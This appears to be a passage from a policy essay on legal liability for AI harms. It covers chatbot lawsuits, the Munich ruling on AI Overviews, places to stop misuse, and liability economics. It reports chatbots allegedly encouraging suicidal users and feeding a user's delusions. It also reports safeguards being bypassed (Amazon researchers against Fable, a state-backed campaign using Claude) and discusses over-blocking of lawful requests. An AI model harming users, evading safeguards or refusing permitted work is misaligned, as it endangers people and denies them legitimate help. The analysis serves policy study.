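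Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say she ruled that the output is not protected speech because no human intended to express anything. Their summary goes further than her decision, since she left the company free to raise the defence again with evidence.

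The intention argument is also weaker than it sounds. People have a right to receive information, and the information's value to them does not depend on how a machine produced it. If a state fined companies whose chatbots criticised the governor, a court would surely see a free speech problem. But even human speech can lead to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. No AI company is likely to concede that, so claimants can rely on the case less than its facts suggest.

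On the second defence, Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it. Failing to check users' ages is a defect in the app, while a particular sentence about death is expression. The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot's personality, because the developer designs it but users experience it only as sentences. In a request to group eight lawsuits against OpenAI, reproduced with Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs complain of ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its human-like manner and its habit of agreeing with users. These look more like design features than ideas, but OpenAI can reply that changing them would change what the chatbot says.

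Garcia also sued Google and Character Technologies' two founders. According to Tech Justice Law, the judge kept them in the case, partly because Garcia had adequately alleged that Google gave Character Technologies significant help and knew of the dangers. Someone harmed by a small firm's product could therefore have a way to seek damages from a richer partner.

The case never reached a jury. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling therefore remains a single trial judge's view of untested allegations, and no appeals court will review it. The speech question has since come up in a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow told a federal court that OpenAI cannot hide behind the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI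 In Shooting Suit*.

### How OpenAI won *Walters* on fault

A company may win without special immunity because it did nothing wrong. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented the accusation when Riehl asked it to summarise a real lawsuit that did not involve Walters. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230, but a Georgia judge still granted it *summary judgment* in May 2025, meaning that the judge had reviewed the evidence and found nothing for a jury to decide.

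The judge gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon found that the story was false. Walters admitted he had suffered no loss, and Riehl never published the claim.

The remaining reason was that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had to prove at least negligence, and as a public figure he also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The judge found neither. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had told users that they would still occur. Walters replied that it was careless to release a system known to produce false statements. The judge rejected this argument because accepting it would have meant strict liability, which defamation law does not impose.

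*Walters* is one of the few final rulings in this area, but its facts were unusually good for OpenAI because a single sceptical reader saw the false statement and checked it. A company that kept repeating an accusation after its victim complained would find the same defence much harder to make. A general warning about factual errors also does little to alert users that a chatbot might encourage a suicidal teenager.

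The reasoning on fault could still help developers in other negligence cases. If industry-standard effort and a clear warning amount to reasonable care, the leading laboratories will often have taken it. That reasoning is the best evidence in the case law for a stricter statute. In some states, plaintiffs can avoid the problem by relying on product liability. The parents in *Raine* argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California law allows that argument for some products without proof that the manufacturer was careless, but a court must first accept that ChatGPT is a product.

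### When a user or a criminal commits the final act

A claimant must also prove that the output caused the injury, although the user chose what to do next. Courts have traditionally regarded suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions where the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse, or where the defendant had charge of the person, as a hospital does. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is even less like a therapist than those counsellors were. The families can reply that ChatGPT, unlike a church counsellor, is mass-produced and designed to keep people talking.

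OpenAI answered the *Raine* complaint in November 2025, saying that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the service, since its terms forbid users to discuss suicide in this way or to bypass its safeguards.

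Neither of OpenAI's main points settles the matter. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be its only cause, and a person who is already vulnerable may be easier to push toward harm. The hundred referrals are evidence that a safeguard worked, but also that the system detected the danger a hundred times and continued the conversation. A jury would need the complete records to choose between these readings.

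No jury is close to holding an AI company responsible for its model's outputs. In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco grouped *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT, against the wishes of Adam Raine's father, and put off any dispute over whether the complaints were legally sound until a new judge took over. Five of the eight cases in the original request to group them concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the cases were still pending at the start of December. More keep arriving, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026) filed in October, one of them over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

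Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). States may have an easier task than families. A state seeking a penalty for misleading consumers, for example, normally does not have to prove that the company caused a particular person's death.

The causal chain from a chatbot's output to the harm is longer when the user attacks someone else. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026 to pause a related federal lawsuit. The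 judge decided only that the state case might not resolve everything in the federal one, though some headlines made the ruling sound like a defeat for OpenAI on the substance.

Survivors and families from Tumbler Ridge filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April, alleging that it should have reported the attacker and that it supplied a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. It denies having the "special duty to warn" that the law places on psychotherapists, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

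OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Florida State University shooting, saying that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI staff had discussed calling the police eight months earlier.

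The two allegations in the Tumbler Ridge suits need different answers. American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime without a special relationship to the criminal or the victim. *Tarasoff* made an exception for therapists, and a court would have to extend it a long way to cover a chatbot company. Under existing law, OpenAI has a strong argument that it had no such duty.

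It does not answer the claim that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely or more deadly. People have a duty not to create danger by their own conduct, and a third person's act does not always break the chain of causation if the risk of that act is what made the conduct dangerous. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find the disc jockey forced another driver off the road, killing him. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its free speech defence. The comparison is limited because the teenagers were reckless rather than murderous, and courts are less willing to call a deliberate killing foreseeable. The 1,800 refusals may also help OpenAI more here than on the question of warning, because they suggest that the product usually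 worked as it should.

A victim who wants protection rather than money may find it easier to get help from a court. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within days a California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge did not have to decide whether OpenAI had caused any harm before issuing the emergency order.

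### The German ruling on Google's AI answers

A court in Munich also issued an injunction without awarding damages, this time against Google, but it went much further on who is responsible for an AI's words. In January 2026, people who searched for a German publishing house on Google could see an "AI Overview", a summary that a model writes above the ordinary results. It said that the publisher was known for dubious practices and lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. The overview's leading source, a law firm's warning about other businesses, did not mention the publisher.

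The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Google told them to use an online form, which they did, and on 24 February it asked for more information. By the time the court ruled on 28 May, Google was showing a different overview. In LG München I (2026), the court still forbade Google to repeat most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

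Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* that German law distinguishes direct interferers, who unlawfully interfere with someone's rights by their own conduct, from indirect interferers, who only contribute to someone else's interference. Search engines have traditionally counted as indirect interferers for the pages they list, which carries weaker responsibility, and have had to act only after learning of an obvious violation.

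The Munich court treated Google as directly liable for the AI overview. The overview used its own words and structure, began with "yes" in response to a search about fraud, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the model that generated it. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that a false statement is not excused because others can check it, and that the overview would be of little use if nobody could rely on it.

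The court also noted that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The websites had never made the false claims, so only Google could withdraw them. This point is persuasive and applies equally to Section 230 when a model invents an accusation.

The legal basis differs from that of the American cases. The publishers asked for an injunction, which in Germany requires an unlawful interference and a risk of repetition, but not fault. Walters sought damages, for which Georgia law required both fault and harm. German law normally requires fault for damages too, so the ruling does not establish that Google would have to compensate the publishers. The EU's protection for online hosts did not help Google, because the court treated the overview as Google's own content.

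The court suggested that a company might have to check an overview only after someone complains, but it did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained and Google had not checked. A later court could therefore read the decision as covering only companies that ignore a complaint. The decision is also an interim ruling by a regional court, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

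### What the courts have settled

As of early December 2026, existing law is more useful to victims than it looked when courts dismissed most claims about algorithms at an early stage. But victims whose lawsuits are allowed to continue are still far from winning compensation. A legislature could answer some of the open questions in a sentence, for example by declaring that a chatbot is a product.

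Courts have decided that:

- Section 230 does not protect content that a company itself creates, although this rule predates generative AI.
- OpenAI owed Walters nothing for ChatGPT's false accusation.

Preliminary rulings suggest that:

- Meta may count as the creator of advertisements that its AI tools write (*Bouck*).
- A chatbot app can be a product, at least for claims about its design, and its output may not be speech (*Garcia*).
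- Google is responsible for its AI Overviews as its own statements under German law.

No American appellate court appears to have addressed:

- whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers;
- whether the First Amendment protects them;
- whether a user's suicide or crime relieves the chatbot's developer of liability;
- whether the developer must warn the police or a likely victim.

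## Where misuse can best be stopped: the model, the service, the user or the target

Curl and Rozenshtein start from the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Lawyers now call this person the *cheapest cost avoider*, whether or not they did anything wrong. Suppose sparks from a railway burn $1,000 of a farmer's wheat every year. The railway could fit spark guards for $100, while the farmer's only option is to leave a strip of land empty at a cost of $300. If the railway has to pay for the wheat, it will fit the guards.

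Deliberate misuse complicates this, because the criminal could avoid the harm simply by not committing the crime. That is a good reason to punish criminals, but punishment does little to stop those whom the police cannot catch or deter. For them, legislators need to find where else a precaution would be least burdensome, counting any lawful uses it prevents. In case C, where a criminal gets expert help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, they have four places to consider.

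| Place | Who acts | Against a cyberattack | Against a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | Leave hacking material out of training | Leave out material on dangerous pathogens |
| The service | Developer or deployer | Watch accounts for signs of an attack | Give full answers only to vetted scientists |
| The user | Companies, police and governments | Prosecute hackers | Check who is asking |
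| The target | Software makers, DNA suppliers and others | Fix flaws in software | Screen orders for DNA |

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, ask when it makes sense to limit what a model can do or who may use it. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires an ability and uses it, the harm reaches its victims, and society responds. Restrictions on abilities come at the start of the chain, when the developer knows least about what anyone intends, so they are often blunt. Almost all of them also hinder lawful uses. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and measure it by multiplying two ratios:

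value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of lawful uses caught by mistake) × (effect on a misuse ÷ effect on a lawful use)

A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the value of the lawful uses it blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a misuse, and a filter blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of lawful requests. If the average misuse does 100 times as much harm as a lawful request does good, the filter prevents about nine times as much harm as it does, and is well worth having. If a misuse does only five times as much harm, the filter prevents less than half as much harm as it does.

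Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities, so the formula is more useful for comparing risks than for measuring any single one. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that limits on AI capabilities are justified when later defences are inadequate, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. Governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, for example, because defending against them is so hard.

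### The argument for defending elsewhere

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think developers and legislators put too much effort into making models safe. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from March 2024, they argue that the danger of an output usually depends on its context, which the model lacks. A scam email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the scammer doesn't need to show the model. To prevent such emails, a developer would have to stop the model from writing emails at all.

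Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They make an exception for material that is harmful regardless of its use, such as child abuse images.

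The two sides disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Anderljung and Hazell also doubt that a filter could separate scams from marketing, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company hosting a model can examine an account's whole history and find abuse that no single request reveals. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, seems right to argue that some precautions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules are unhelpful. The argument that models lack the context to recognize misuse has also weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents. An agent that searches a company's network for flaws has much more context than a model that writes one email, though it may still be unable to tell whether the company hired the person instructing it.

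### At the model: what Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, shortly before publishing the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that leaving out dangerous training material had reduced the model's hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed material about hacking from both the model's training text and its practice exercises, but kept general programming. The released model scored 81% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these cuts.

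The released model therefore solved 81% of the tasks instead of 90.5%, which doubled its failures. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, probably because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering also affects defenders, who need the same ability to find flaws in their own software.

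Filtering may work better for biology, where more of the danger lies in specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject but did about as well on unrelated tasks, and the effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. However, the models could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. They also had only 6.9 billion parameters, compared with nearly 3 trillion for Kimi K3, so the method may work differently in much larger models.

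### At the service: one model with two levels of access

A company that runs its model on its own servers can give different customers different abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic vets them before giving them access. OpenAI also gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with advanced hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

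Tiered access improves the targetedness ratio, because a hospital's security team can get help that an anonymous customer cannot. The restrictions can have little effect on other lawful users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on one test of scientific research, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The effect is likely to be larger for people who work closer to the danger. IntuitionLabs reports that an August 2026 update made Fable pass about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model. If the update let few dangerous requests through, most of the earlier interventions had been unnecessary.

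Monitoring adds a second layer of protection but somewhat reduces privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to look for abuse. The best-known success came before Mythos. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described an operation that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected, but the attackers had already succeeded in a few cases. Monitoring can therefore cut short an attack that safeguards failed to prevent, though published cases cannot show how many attacks a company misses.

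### At the user: identity checks, prosecution and export controls

Companies and governments can also try to keep dangerous abilities away from particular people. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers check customers against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, much as banks do. Organisations are easier to check than individuals because they leave a public record. Such checks also miss people with no record who later decide to commit a crime.

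Criminal penalties need no cooperation from the developer. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the US Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The order relies on existing criminal offences, so it places almost no burden on lawful users, but it does little to deter attackers abroad.

Ten days later, the US government tried a much blunter method. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards on an earlier version of Fable, which exposed the underlying model's hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the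 United States. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order did very badly by Anderljung and Hazell's measure, because nearly everyone who lost access was a lawful user. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos. It later lifted the controls altogether after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* treats the episode as an example of the uncertainty that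 arises without a clear statute. A government that wants to limit access to a model in an emergency needs rules that the company can carry out.

### At the target: DNA orders and software updates

Researchers once used a drug-discovery program to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours, but someone would still have had to make the molecules to use them as weapons. Anderljung and Hazell think that checks at this later stage probably matter more than limits on the AI, and suggest that companies that make chemicals to order should screen their customers' requests.

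Some suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders to prevent misuse. Laboratories send them a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post. The supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group often estimated to cover about 80% of the market, have agreed to do this. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

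Screening is well targeted, because most scientists never order anything on the list and those who do can explain why. But the software needs updating. In *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported that screening software did not reliably recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. Coverage remains a problem, because a buyer refused by one supplier can go to another that does not screen.

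For cyberattacks, the equivalent is to repair the software before anyone exploits it. AI helps with this, and Anthropic has given early access to organisations that defend important systems. But AI also shortens the time defenders have. In testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to turn a publicly known flaw in Windows into a working attack, according to Axios. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a study of the period between Firefox's developers publishing a security fix and users receiving it. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, produced working attacks from such fixes for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers could shorten that period, which would protect users whichever model an attacker had.

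The people who must defend the targets of misuse often have the least money. A small hospital may run old software that nobody maintains, and volunteers write much of the open-source code that companies depend on. The broad federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June 2026 would have given more support to maintainers of critical open-source software, according to American Action Forum. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences impose a large cost on the rest of society, and think developers have a moral duty to bear some of it because they profit from AI. It can be fair for a developer to help pay for a software update even when it is cheapest for the hospital to install it.

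### What changes when anyone can download the model

Open-weight models weaken every measure except those at the target, because the developer cannot monitor downloaded copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. Some developers also release models with few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Users can still be prosecuted, but without the developer's records as evidence. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, which is why Moonshot chose it.

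How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open-weight models did about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run than their closed rivals, according to The Decoder.

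A six-month lag is long enough for defenders to find and repair many flaws with a restricted model before attackers can download an equivalent. If defenders get that head start, Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it is no longer possible to keep these abilities in well-meaning hands. But the head start helps little if an organisation takes a year to install an update. Developers of open-weight models can also delay release. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. That delay gives the company time to test the model but leaves everyone else little time to prepare.

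American policy on open-weight models has been mostly permissive. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish such models. By July 2026 officials were discussing how to make open models less appealing, according to Fortune, and politicians were considering how to stop Chinese companies from training models on American models' answers. A ban on American releases would do little by itself, because several leading open-weight models are Chinese. China may impose its own limits. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, AsiaOne reports.

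While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, a position that suited Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. The final Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

### How much harm does AI add?

Much of this debate concerns *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, older models and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recommends identifying a specific threat, then asking how serious it already is, which defences exist, what the model adds and how easily people could defend against the added risk. Narayanan and Kapoor applied this framework in 2024 and judged the marginal risk of open models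 to be low for automatically finding software flaws but substantial for sexual images made without consent.

The EU's Code of Practice contains a version of this test. It excuses a developer from its commitment to protect a model against theft if people can already download a more capable one. Moonshot reasoned similarly, saying it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open weights. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the hacking test, more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But every release raises the baseline for the next. Companies could take turns releasing slightly stronger models until anyone could download a very dangerous one.

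There is now strong evidence that AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. One way it helps is by reducing the work involved. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent scam emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received personalised emails that AI had researched and written with almost no human work, 54% clicked on the link, the same as for emails by human experts and compared with 12% for a generic scam. The Firefox study shows that AI also gives attackers skills they lack, since few people could write such an attack themselves. The low estimate from 2024 is therefore out of date. Neither experiment measures how many more people become victims, which also depends on how quickly defenders improve.

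The evidence on biology is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four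 of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI gave novices knowledge much faster than it gave them practical skill. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the hard parts of making a biological weapon lie outside the model, and it strengthens the case for screening DNA orders. The evidence is weaker for the present, because the participants used models from mid-2025. The trial also tested novices, while a trained biologist with bad intentions would already have the practical skill they lacked. And with 153 participants, it could easily have missed an effect that matters to one person in a thousand, and even an effect that rare would be enough if the weapon could start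 an epidemic.

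## Whether the threat of damages can prevent a catastrophe

A developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic probably could not pay all the damages it owed, but the threat of having to pay even part of them might still make it more careful beforehand.

### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that appeared in a law journal in 1984, identified four conditions that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better:

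1. *Who knows more about the risk.* If companies understand it better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it lets companies choose the precautions.
2. *Whether the injurer can pay.* A company that could never pay for the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it.
3. *Whether the injurer may escape suit.* A company has less to fear if victims cannot identify it or will not bother to sue.
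4. *Administrative cost.* Courts act only after an accident, while regulators have to supervise companies that may never hurt anyone.

| Condition | Everyday harm, such as one person's injury | Catastrophe, such as an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Usually the developer or deployer | The developer, but nobody knows reliably how to prevent the worst outcomes |
| Can the injurer pay? | A large developer can; a small company may not | Almost certainly not in full |
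| May it escape suit? | Often, if the loss is small or the victim does not know that AI caused it | Yes, if nobody can trace the weapon to a model or the courts have stopped working |
| Which costs less to run? | Liability, since most uses harm nobody | Liability, but supervising a few developers is cheap compared with the harm |

Shavell concluded that liability works well for ordinary accidents, while major hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. He wrote long before modern AI, but an epidemic that someone started with a model's help would be one of those major hazards.

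The first condition is the strongest reason to disagree. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for an AI agent's crime, argues in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024) that officials will struggle to match the laboratories' expertise. He says even the laboratories do not know how to build safe systems, so the law should make them find out. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against requiring laboratories to guard a model from theft or let outsiders test it, because officials can impose those duties without knowing how to make the model safe.

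Liability is not ideal for everyday harms either. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. Someone who loses $300 to an AI-written scam is unlikely to sue. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that election interference rarely gives anyone a legal claim, and that a court may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the country.

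### A precaution that a developer would skip

Economists usually assume that society wants to keep this sum as low as possible:

total cost = cost of care + (probability of harm × size of harm)

A company that always had to pay for all the harm it caused would face the same sum, so it would choose the precautions that suit society. The trouble starts when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its model might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Spending $200 million on care would halve the probability. (The figures are only an illustration.)

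| | Without care | With care | Saved by care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.05% | |
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer's expected loss | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

Society would gain $500 million from a precaution that costs $200 million, but the developer would gain only $25 million because it cannot lose more than it has. It therefore skips the precaution. Weil points out in the magazine Noema that once an award would bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm might get.

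The developer in this example is strictly liable, but a negligence rule would not change its decision. If a court could recognise the $200 million precaution as reasonable care, a developer that took it would owe nothing. It would then save the full $50 million, which is still less than the precaution costs. Under strict liability, only a developer with more than $400 billion to lose would pay for the precaution. A few companies, including Google's parent, are worth more than that, though much of their value might disappear after such a disaster.

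The calculation counts only money. Managers may also fear prison or disgrace, and an epidemic could kill them too. These are reasons for care, but managers have them whether or not anyone can sue the company.

### Character.AI ran out of money without a catastrophe

A company can be unable to pay even for harms much smaller than a catastrophe, as the case of Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, shows. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after the defendants in *Garcia* said they had agreed to settle. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

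In December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, as Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

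The bids total about $52 million. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a crash that killed one person while Autopilot software was on. A verdict that size against Character.AI would have been more than four times what its assets sold for.

Lawsuits were not the main reason for Character.ai's bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The case is therefore poor evidence that liability destroys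 AI companies. It does suggest that a start-up may have little left to lose by the time a claim reaches a jury, and a company that expects to fail before then has little reason to fear the verdict.

A bankrupt company may also be able to sell its product without passing on its debts to victims. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) describes such sales as one of the most common tools in American bankruptcy. The buyer can then run the same chatbot without paying for past injuries, while injured people normally have to share the sale money with other creditors. The early court filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain what would happen to the lawsuits.

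### Whether liability has made other industries safer

As with innovation, the evidence on safety has to come from other industries. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents, raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Loughran (2001), in a RAND study of similar laws, found no such effect.

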